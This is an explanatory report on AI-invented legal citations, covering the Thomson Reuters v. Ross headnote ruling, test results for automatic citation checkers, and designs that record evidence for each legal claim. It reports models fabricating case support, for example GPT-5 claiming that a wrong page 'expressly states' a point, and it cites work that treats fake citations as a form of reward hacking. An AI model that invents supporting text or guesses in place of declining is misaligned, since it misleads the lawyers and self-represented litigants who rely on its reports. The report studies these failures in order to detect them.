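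People without lawyers are in the weakest position because they have no commercial database and often don't know that a model can invent cases. Liu and colleagues warn that if safe use of AI requires a subscription, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky than going without one, which would cancel much of the benefit AI offers people who represent themselves.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The law on copying headnotes affects who can build a substitute. Ross Intelligence, a startup, sold a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. The engine didn't write its own text, so it couldn't invent a case.

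To train its software, Ross needed questions matched with good and bad answers. It hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, notes that the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's software was therefore learning from Westlaw's editors' judgement about which words in an opinion support which point of law.

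The trial court held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed. It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright. It also held that Ross's copying was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, because Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court didn't decide whether the Key Number System is original, because Ross never argued the point.

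Ross objects that the courts have protected sentences that belong to the public. A headnote may follow the judge's wording closely, and Thomson Reuters's own guidelines generally direct editors to do so. According to Law360, Ross argued that a sentence can't be free to copy inside an opinion and protected once an editor lifts it out. It also said it had used only about 25,000 of 28 million headnotes, less than 0.1%. Thomson Reuters replied that its attorney-editors create the material and that nobody may use it without consent.

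A headnote is most reliable as an aid to checking when it stays close to the court's words, but that closeness weakens the publisher's copyright claim. The 2,243 headnotes were an easier case for Thomson Reuters because the trial judge selected those where the memo's question resembled the headnote and differed clearly from the opinion.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. For example, there are few ways to state accurately that a landlord must give 30 days' notice. Ross has since asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

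The ruling leaves the opinions free for anyone to use. A rival can pay its own editors, or have a model write summaries from the opinions, but it can't train a competing product on Westlaw's headnotes without a licence. Thomson Reuters has used the headnotes to train its own search tool, WestSearch Plus. ARL's *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information* reports that in April 2026, however, the same court refused to order UpCodes, a website of building codes, to stop publishing private standards that governments had written into law.

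### The case against the publishers

Critics can argue that a smaller role for the publishers would do more good than harm. Free Law Project (2025), the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, joined several startups in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), which supported Ross. It maintains that the law belongs to everyone, not only to people who can afford expensive subscriptions, and that limits on the use of legal information hold back new tools. The group behind the brief has its own interest in the outcome, and its members include Paxton AI, whose citation checker Feldman used.

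Price is the critics' strongest point. A lawyer interviewed by Computing said that specialist legal AI tools cost a few hundred dollars per person per month, and that this tempts people to find workarounds. Most of the American entries in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, who mostly don't have Westlaw and so would lose nothing if it closed. A complete free database would help them more than a better citator they can't afford. It would let them, and anyone they ask for help, detect invented cases and quotations, which make up a large share of judges' complaints.

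The publishers also make mistakes. Their citators disagree with each other about many later decisions, and CoCounsel wrote the draft in *Farris*. Yet fear of AI errors helps to sell their products. Roth contrasted the company's tools with ChatGPT by asking, "Do you want your lawyers relying on it?" Thomson Reuters markets its products as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". The company has a reason to stress the danger of general chatbots, and courts' warnings about invented cases help its marketing. That doesn't make the warnings false, but a buyer should want error rates measured by someone other than the seller.

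This argument is weaker for currency. Most of the free substitutes in the table provide the text and leave readers to interpret it, and a person who can't afford Westlaw usually can't afford to pay a lawyer for 25 hours of reading either. Free Law Project hopes to fill this gap with its own citator. If it works, the publishers will lose their clearest advantage over a free database.

Free services still cost money to run. Canada's law societies fund CanLII, while the Factbook depended on a government agency that could close it in a day. Free Law Project relies on volunteers for its expert labels. A public database that courts and lawyers depended on would need steady funding for corrections as well as for collecting opinions, since a missing page or a misread overruling does as much harm in a free service as in an expensive one.

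## How well do automatic citation checkers work?

Automatic checkers find most invented cases. They are much worse at detecting a wrong page number or a false description of a real case, and some flag more correct citations than faulty ones.

### The parts of a checker

A checker first has to find the citations in a document. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a free service that does this with Eyecite, a program the nonprofit built with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab after analysing more than 50 million citations. The service then looks up each citation in CourtListener's index. In an example from Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), the service receives a sentence that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* as "576 US 644", changes the citation to the standard form, 576 U.S. 644, and returns the matching opinion. The index held nearly ten million citations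 in April 2024 and now holds 18,119,492.

The software next compares the case name in the document with the name in the index. Lawyers abbreviate names, so it has to accept near matches. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI requires 80% similarity. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a journalist tried it on a citation to a genuine case against the "U.S. Dep't of Justice". The index spelled out "United States Department of Justice", so the similarity was 71.7% and the program marked the citation invalid. A lower threshold would have accepted the citation, but would also accept more wrong cases with similar names.

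Checking a quotation takes a text search of the court opinion. Lawyers may change a quotation if they mark the change with brackets or ellipses, so the search has to allow for that. Finally, a language model or a person has to judge whether the opinion supports the claim.

| Part | Which check it serves | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the citations | All of them | Pattern matching, sometimes a model |
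| Look them up | Existence | Database lookup |
| Compare the names | Identity | Text comparison with a threshold |
| Search for the quoted words | Quotation | Text search in the opinion |
| Judge the passage | Support | A model or a person |

As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the lookup and the name comparison need only an index, while the last two steps need the opinion itself. None of the five parts detects that a court has overruled the case, and Hicks refers readers to a commercial citator for that.

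### Liu and colleagues' test

Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 excerpts to test checkers. They took 1,000 passages from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors of their five types into half of them. The other 300 excerpts are language model statements about what a real case decided. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. In the full set, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations are faulty. The researchers kept 390 excerpts for the test.

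Their checker was an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. It had eight possible actions, including looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching the text of an opinion and searching the web. After each action it updated a list of the citations, quotations and claimed holdings in the excerpt, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It had to stop after 30 steps.

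Liu and colleagues ran this agent with five models. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and a limit of 30 turns. They measured precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall, the share of faulty items that the checker flagged. The table gives both as percentages for four of the six systems and breaks recall down by error type.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
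|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8 | 76.1 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 41.1 |
| Non-existent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 58.1 |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 49.1 |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8 | 3.6 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 31.0 |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 45.8 |

Searching helped GPT-5 a great deal. Without tools, its recall was 58.2% and its precision 36.9%.

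The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate how well the checkers detect fakes. The researchers made these citations with court reporters that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. A model that has learned the names of the real reporters can spot such a citation without looking anything up. The citation for the invented *Varghese* decision had a real reporter and a believable volume and page. Fakes of that kind are harder to tell from genuine citations that the index lacks.

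Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pinpoint citations to free copies that lack page numbers. GPT-5 reached the step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, which accounts for 36.7% of the errors it missed. The agent wasted some of its steps by looking up the same citation more than once, which happened in 39.7% of excerpts. Another 30.6% of the missed errors came from faults such as stopping early, overlooking a claim or giving the answer in the wrong format.

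Checking whole briefs would be harder. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps on excerpts with about 3.5 citations each, so at that rate a brief with 50 citations would take about 220 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

The agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief cited a case at 216 F.3d 659 when the correct volume was 276. Liu and colleagues first counted such findings as false alarms, then corrected their answer key.

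### A brief with 50 citations

Suppose a lawyer runs a checker on a brief with 50 citations, of which 12 are faulty, about the same share as in the test set. Assume also that:

- each faulty citation contains one error, and the mix of error types matches the test;
- the checker does as well on the whole brief as on short excerpts;
- every false alarm concerns a different sound citation.

GPT-5's recall is 84.4%, so it flags about 10 of the 12 faulty citations. Its precision is only 40.8%, so those 10 are among about 25 citations it flags, and the other 15 are sound.

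Most briefs probably contain fewer errors than that. The right-hand columns of the next table show a brief with only 2 faulty citations, assuming the checker flags sound citations at the same rate as before.

| | GPT-5, 12 faulty | Claude Code, 12 faulty | GPT-5, 2 faulty | Claude Code, 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty citations flagged | 10.1 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Faulty citations missed | 1.9 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
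| Sound citations flagged | 14.7 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 3.0 |
| Precision | 41% | 76% | 8% | 30% |

Recall is the same in both briefs, but precision falls steeply when there are fewer errors. A lawyer therefore can't use a precision figure from a test set to predict what share of the flags in a real brief will be right.

Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

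Claude Code scores 68.8% and the GPT-5 agent 55.0%. The score weights misses and false alarms equally, which few users would do. A lawyer might reasonably prefer the GPT-5 agent, because missing an invented case may lead to a fine, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. A court clerk who screens filings has more reason to choose Claude Code, because a false alarm might lead the clerk to wrongly accuse someone.

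### Genuine citations that the index lacks

CourtListener's lookup couldn't find 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code about 11%. The weaker models apparently treated a citation's absence from the index as proof that it was made up.

How much absence proves depends on how complete the index is. Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations and invents 6.57% of them, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. That makes about 66 invented citations and 934 genuine ones. Assume that the lookup never finds an invented citation. (The 6.57% includes some real numbers attached to the wrong case names, which a lookup would find, so 66 is a little high.) When the researchers looked up 27,949 distinct citations from real briefs, CourtListener lacked 2,854, or 10.2%. At that rate it would lack about 95 of the 934 genuine citations.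 The lookup would therefore fail for 161 citations, and the chance that any one of them is invented would be

66 / (66 + 95) = 41%

So more than half of the citations the lookup can't find would be genuine. If the index lacked only one genuine citation in 1,000, the lookup would fail to find about 67, and 99% of those would be invented.

In Goldman's terms, a failed lookup multiplies the odds that a citation is invented by about 10 for the incomplete index and by 1,000 for the nearly complete one. The resulting odds also depend on how common invented citations were to begin with. If one of a careful lawyer's 1,000 citations were invented, the lookup in the incomplete index would fail for about 103, and only one of those would be invented.

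These figures may overstate how well an incomplete index works, because free collections are more likely to lack the less famous cases that newer models cite. Canada's CanLII has fewer gaps, but Liu and colleagues report that it doesn't allow automated agents to search it.

A better checker searches other sources when a database has no match for a citation. One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, 2006 WL 644442. CourtListener had no match, but the GPT-5 agent searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case by the same number, and accepted the citation. Of the 132 genuine citations, GPT-5 verified 40 through other sources and left 33 unresolved.

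Claude Code instead searched for the opinion's content, which often turned up the case without its Westlaw number. This avoids false alarms but doesn't check the number, so it could miss an error like the wrong Westlaw number in the Pennsylvania filing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a sensible rule for sources that its checker can't find. The model that checks each citation gets three searches and must answer "real", "fabricated" or "unverifiable". It may answer "fabricated" only if it has positive evidence that the source doesn't exist or is a different work. Judge Castel had such evidence about *Varghese*, including the court clerk's confirmation that the opinion wasn't authentic. A person still has to check the citations marked "unverifiable", but under this rule a real case shouldn't be marked "fabricated" just because it's only on Westlaw.

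### Judging whether an opinion supports a claim

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested the support check alone by giving models the full text of the correct opinion. Their test set, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

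A language model wrote 849 accurate claims after seeing examples from real briefs. The researchers then had a model turn these into false ones. About half of the claims in the final set contradict the court opinion, for instance by changing "affirmed" to "reversed". Another quarter add something the opinion doesn't mention. Seven models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or not found.

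Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B was right 81% of the time, and the other models scored between 90% and 95%. A program that always answered "refuted" would score about 50%. Demir and Canbaz also report how often each model labelled a claim as supported when it wasn't, the error that would let a bad citation into a brief. This rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 19.2% for Llama.

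The kind of false claim made a large difference. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models.

| What the false claim does | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a condition | "Admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Reverses the outcome | "Affirmed" becomes "reversed" | 96% |
| Swaps a name | Another statute or judge from the same opinion | 91% |
| Swaps the speaker | The majority's holding credited to the dissent | 86% |
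| Adds a missing detail | A sentence length that the opinion doesn't give | 81% |
| Adds an argument | A defence that the court supposedly declined to address | 80% |
| Adds a precedent | A relevant case that the opinion never cites | 72% |

The models found contradictions more easily than omissions. They had the most trouble with added precedents, which should be among the easiest errors for ordinary software to catch, since it could search the opinion for the precedent's name. A text search would be safer than a model for some of the checks that developers now give to models.

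Some of the counted errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gave only the number of the statute for that crime, so the answer key labels the claim "not found", but most of the models gave a different answer. A lawyer who knew the statute would probably accept the claim. Demir and Canbaz also used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the real parentheticals that served as examples, which may have given that model some advantage.

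They suggest combining models by majority vote, because all seven failed together on only eight claims. But four or more models failed on 158 claims, so a majority vote could be wrong on up to 4.7% of the set, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Flagging every claim that at least one model marks as doubtful would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

### Wrong pages in the right case

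Verma (2026), a researcher at Bloomberg, set a harder test in *Is this Citation on Point?* Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and corrupted them by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. The models received the text of the cited page and had to decide whether it supported the sentence in the document. A lack of page numbers may explain the models' mistakes in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it couldn't explain their mistakes in this one.

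The fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. In court opinions, they caught 37% to 61% of the citations to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of these and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of the valid citations but caught just 36.5% of those to the wrong page. All the models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the citations to the wrong page.

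In one example, a court had quoted a sentence about reading statements "in context" from page 364 of an opinion about Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a made-up supporting sentence to the page. When GPT-5 missed an error, about two-thirds of its explanations contained a false statement of this kind, such as that the page "expressly states" the point. A lawyer who read the explanation instead of the page would be more confident in a bad citation than before the check.

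In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page for a sentence containing a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. A text search would have caught these errors. Verma instead told the models to look for the quoted words, which raised GPT-5.4's recall on court opinions from 59.8% to 73.2% but also raised its false alarm rate from 13.1% to 19.5%.

The recall rates may be slightly too low. Three legal analysts agreed with the answer key on 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some of the substituted pages may support the sentence after all.

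Verma's results differ from the 97% that Gemini 3 Flash reached on PARCEL partly because PARCEL tests whether a claim has support anywhere in the opinion. Checking the cited page is harder, because a neighbouring page often contains related material that makes a wrong page look right. The invented quotation from *Washington* in Farris's appeal would test both kinds of checking, because it came with a wrong page and a false holding.

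Stronger models have come out since all three studies. They may do better, but newer or larger models weren't always better in Verma's test. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than the older Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5.

### Commercial checkers

Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*, in the ABA Journal, describes seven of the citation checkers available to lawyers, with prices from free to $19.99 or more per document. Some compare citations with a database or apply fixed rules, and others also use a model to judge holdings. The article gives no error rates.

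The available tests are small and informal. The LawNext journalist ran CiteCheck AI on the filing from *Mata*, and it marked all the invented cases as invalid in about 50 seconds. He then added a couple of fake citations to one of his own old briefs, and it caught those too. But it also rejected genuine decisions that had only a Westlaw number, with the same message it gave for the fakes. He preferred a checker that errs on the side of caution, which is reasonable for someone who knows his own sources. But a self-represented litigant who gets that message can't tell from it whether a case is fake or just missing from the index.

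Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes a preview of RealityCheck, BriefCatch's citation checker. The journalist tried it on a brief that a law firm had already admitted contained hallucinations. A trial on one brief with known errors can't show how often the product misses errors or flags valid citations.

University researchers have released a free alternative. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a checker that extracts the citations from a document, then verifies that each case is real and supports the text. It uses an IBM framework that lets developers write rules for the output in ordinary code and reruns the model until its answer follows them. Such rules can guarantee the format of an answer but not its truth. The team tested the tool on 26 court filings with false citations,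 which took about eight minutes per document, but the announcement doesn't say how many errors it found. The team published its test data, so others can measure how many the tool catches.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the commercial checkers on a large set of citations with known answers. In *Flycatcher*, Feldman used Paxton AI's checker and still cited invented cases, but it isn't clear whether the checker missed them or he ignored its warnings.

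## How could a grounded system keep the checks that editors perform?

A grounded system could store the evidence for each claim as it writes the claim, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. Software can copy much of that evidence from what courts and editors have already recorded. Connecting a source to one client's question still takes a person, or a model whose work a person audits.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose such a record, which they call a warrant card. Its fields include the legal context, the sources for each consequential claim with pinpoint locations, a support label and the status of each source. Three more fields would preserve the information that editors and provenance records add: the version of the source, who assigned the treatment label and when, and who read the source.

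### A record for one claim

Suppose a research tool tells a tenant that a notice taped to the front door counts as delivered, and cites *Archer v. Bell*, the invented 1995 decision that the court partly overruled in 2012. The table shows a completed record for that claim, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Check | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and version | *Archer v. Bell*, 1995; court's file, fetched June 10, 2026 | Existence, identity | Copied from the court or publisher |
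| Exact passage | Page 212: "A notice affixed to the front door is delivered." | Quotation | Copied by software from the file |
| Support label | Direct support | Support | Proposed by a model, confirmed by a person |
| Jurisdiction and date | This state; law as of June 10, 2026 | Applicability | Copied for the source; a person compares it with the tenant's facts |
| Treatment | Overruled in part in 2012, on the notice period; followed in 2019, on taped notices | Currency | Copied from a citator; a person confirms which point each label concerns |
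| Treatment assigned by | Citator editor, March 5, 2019 | Currency | Copied, if the publisher releases it |
| Status of the passage | Holding of the majority | Weight | Software finds the majority opinion; a person separates holding from dicta |
| Checked by | Tenant's lawyer, June 11, 2026, who read the 1995 and 2012 opinions | All seven | A person |

Each record covers a single claim, whereas a citator's signal applies to a whole case. If the tool also tells the tenant that the landlord must give 60 days' notice, that claim needs its own record, with the same source and treatment entries but a support label of "out of scope". Taranukhin and Shwartz use that label for a source that doesn't apply because of its date, court or status. The lawyer would see one sound claim and one bad one instead of a red signal on both.

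Their other labels distinguish cases that a yes-or-no check would merge. Support is inferential when a definition or cross-reference supplies a missing step, and partial when the source backs only a narrower statement. A source may also contradict the claim, or discuss the same subject without addressing the claim. "Unsettled" means valid sources conflict or none resolves the question.

If the court overrules *Archer* on taped notices in 2027, software can find every record that relies on page 212 and send it back to a person. Because the 2026 record stores its date, it remains an accurate account of the law on that date.

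### Copying quotations

A model can quote a source by returning the location of a passage, such as the start and end of a sentence on page 212, and leaving ordinary software to copy the text. The three invented quotations in Farris's appeal had no location to copy from, so a tool that worked this way couldn't have produced them. In *Fivehouse*, this method would have made it much harder to lose the word "typically" from the quotation about the agency's record.

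This method prevents altered words, but the model can still point to the wrong sentence or start copying just after "The landlord argues that". Software can reduce the second risk by copying whole sentences, showing the sentences on either side, and stating whether the passage comes from the majority or a dissent. Copying will also reproduce any errors in the stored text, such as gaps where Thomson Reuters's conversion software dropped words, so the record should identify both the passage and the version of the file.

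People edit drafts, so the quotation needs another check before filing, for which a plain text search is enough.

### Testing whether the passage supports the claim

An entailment test checks whether someone who accepts a passage must also accept a claim. The usual verdicts are that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. A model gives the verdict, and a system can then delete or narrow any sentence that fails.

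Models do this fairly well when they have the whole opinion and the false claim contradicts it. But Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that legal support is more than entailment, because a rule interacts with definitions, exceptions and the user's facts. In their example of the veteran's appeal, "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit" follows from the rule, but the advice "you have 30 days" is wrong because the opponent is a federal agency. A test that compares only the first statement with the rule won't catch the wrong deadline.

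One remedy is to give the checker the full rule and the recorded facts. Developers can then check whether the facts matter by running the same question twice, once with the Department of Veterans Affairs as the opponent and once with a private company. If the checker approves 30 days both times, it is not using the facts. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend building tests from such near-miss pairs.

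A checker may also recognise a famous case and answer from memory instead of reading the passage. In *Commit or Abstain?*, an October 2026 study, Demir had ten models match cited cases with their holdings. Given only a citation and five possible holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right one 74.4% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. When Demir replaced the case names and citations in the passages with fictitious ones, the ten models lost only 0.5 to 5.7 points of accuracy. A system could therefore hide the names from its checker with little loss of accuracy, and the checker would then rely more on the passage.

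### Citator labels and known fabrications

A retrieval system can attach a citator's label to each passage before the model writes. For *Archer*, the prompt would state that a 2012 decision overruled it on the notice period. Taranukhin and Shwartz would also store treatment history in the search index so that the ranking step can use it. The prompt should also include the paragraph from the later opinion, because a label alone doesn't show which point the court rejected.

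Having the labels doesn't guarantee good answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had KeyCite markers in 2024, but in the clean-up doctrine example from Magesh and colleagues, it apparently dropped the citation to an overruled case and kept the rule that came from it. A safer design would also apply the labels to sentences, removing any that no current source supports.

Developers also need permission to use the labels. KeyCite and Shepard's are proprietary, and Free Law Project's public citator is still in preparation. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn against a simple comparison between a system with a commercial treatment history and one with only public texts.

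Known fabrications are a smaller problem and can be handled more mechanically. When a court attaches an invented opinion to an order, as Judge Castel did with *Varghese*, the collection should keep the order but leave the attachment out of the search index. LexisNexis and Westlaw did much the same, but only some days after the text went online. A system can do this when it first loads the document, if a person or software recognises that the attached opinion is fake.

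A list of invented cases that courts have identified would also help, but each entry has to pair the case name with the citation number. The citation for *Varghese* leads to a page of a real decision, so a filter that blocked the number alone would hide a genuine case. The list can't include cases that models haven't invented yet, so the system has to require a document from a court to catch those.

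### Why models answer when they should decline

A catalogue search for a book that doesn't exist returns nothing, but a language model given the same request tends to produce a title. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' false claims partly to facts with no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a model will invent at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. Reporter citations are similar, since nothing in a case's name predicts its volume and page. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the tests that developers try to do well on reward guessing.

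Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from declining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai and colleagues point out that this also holds for models with retrieval, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

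They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream tests, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

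Some tests have started to score models on whether they avoid false claims. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gave 8% of the weight in its main index to accuracy on a factual knowledge test and 4% to avoiding wrong answers on it. The firm has since revised the index. It also runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

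Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the knowledge test, covers several fields including law. It reports a hallucination rate, defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

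These rates leave out the questions a model answers correctly, so Astra's 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score on the test, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had a rate of only 8%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, so a user needs both the hallucination rate and the percentage answered correctly.

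OpenAI's rate improved from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions, with no drop in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 51% isn't comparable with the later 59% because the questions changed.

### Removing the right holding

Demir tested the same tendency on legal authority, using the 5,314 test passages from an existing dataset called CaseHOLD. Each passage comes from a court opinion and is missing the parenthetical note that states a cited case's holding. A model has to pick the missing note from five possible holdings. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. He also added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct.

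Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, did worst. All six chose the same wrong holding for a passage about whether a court could offer an appellant a fairer remedy.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the 1,670 passages. But it declined to choose in 26% of the passages where the right holding was present, while no generative model did so in more than 8%. A system that declines this often would have lawyers searching for authority that the system already had.

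Asking a generative model how sure it is didn't reliably reveal when every option was wrong. In a trial on 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 0.91 in its choices when no option was correct. Rejecting answers with confidence below 0.90 reduced the errors, but a developer needs passages with known answers to find a threshold that works.

Most of the generative models were inexpensive ones on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. The test also made it especially tempting to answer when the right holding was missing, because the substitute resembled it. In real research, the right authority may instead come from another state's law or have been overruled, and Demir didn't test those situations.

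### What a second model's agreement costs

A system can accept an answer only when a second model gives the same one, and send the rest to a person. Demir tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the first model and pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, as the second. The second model added about 1% to the computing cost. Demir counted a review as needless if the system sent an answer to a person even though the right holding was among the options.

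To compare the two arrangements, he scored each one by

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. The table applies the formula to his results, which come from 3,720 passages that he hadn't used to tune the system.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if the second model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
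| Needless reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Cost if k = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Cost if k = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Cost if k = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

Per 1,000 questions, the second model prevents 90 wrong citations and causes 97 more needless reviews. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than 97/90, or about 1.1, times as harmful as a needless review. Few lawyers would put this ratio, k, that low, since a needless review takes only a lookup and a wrong citation can lose a client's case. Demir found no measured value for k and leaves the choice to the lawyer or firm. At k = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

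The needless reviews are only part of the extra work, because a person also has to look at each passage the system flags when there is no right holding. Demir's scoring counts those flags as correct, so the total review rate is higher than 12.7%.

The break-even ratio also depends on how often the right authority is missing. Demir removed it from 31% of the passages, and those passages account for about two-thirds of Gemini's wrong citations. If the right holding were always among the options, Gemini would cite the wrong authority in about 10% of passages, while the second model would add needless reviews in about 14%. Even if the second model caught every error, k would have to be above 1.4 for the check to be worth using. The check would therefore help less in a tool with a nearly complete collection, although it would probably still be worthwhile.

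### Labour, shared errors and trust

The most obvious objection to claim records is that they need expert labour. For a test set in a narrow area of law, Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that drafting the claims and source links takes 10 to 20 minutes per question, and that legal review of difficult questions takes another 20 to 40 minutes. If a lawyer needed 10 minutes to review each record, reviewing a memo with 12 important claims would take two hours.

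The source, passage and treatment entries for page 212 of *Archer* are the same for every tenant, so a publisher can create them once and spread the cost over many users, as it does with headnotes. The support and applicability entries depend on the claim, and lawyers already have a duty to check them. Taranukhin and Shwartz also accept simpler records for tasks such as translation or explaining a term.

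People without lawyers have no one to fill in the remaining fields. A 2022 study cited by Taranukhin and Shwartz found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. A tool for these users could show that the human-check field is empty and limit its answer to what the sources establish. For example, it could explain how to file an appeal but ask which court decided the case before giving a deadline.

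A second difficulty is that a checker shares errors with the model it checks. In Demir's test, a wrong citation passed the check only when both models chose the same wrong holding, which happened for about half of Gemini's wrong citations. If pplx-decider had spread its wrong choices evenly over the five holdings, it would have matched only about 11% of the wrong holdings that Gemini chose in the passages with no right answer. An even spread isn't a realistic standard, because some holdings are clearly off the subject, but the gap suggests that similar wording misled both models.

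Training one model on another's output makes this worse. Demir trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce Jev's probabilities, and it was 63.8% accurate, against 63.9% for Jev. Qwen3-8B is small enough for a law firm to run on its own computers, which is useful if the firm can't send client documents to an outside company. But the copy would be nearly useless as a check on Jev, because it learned Jev's mistakes too. A person who reads the opinion is more likely to make different mistakes.

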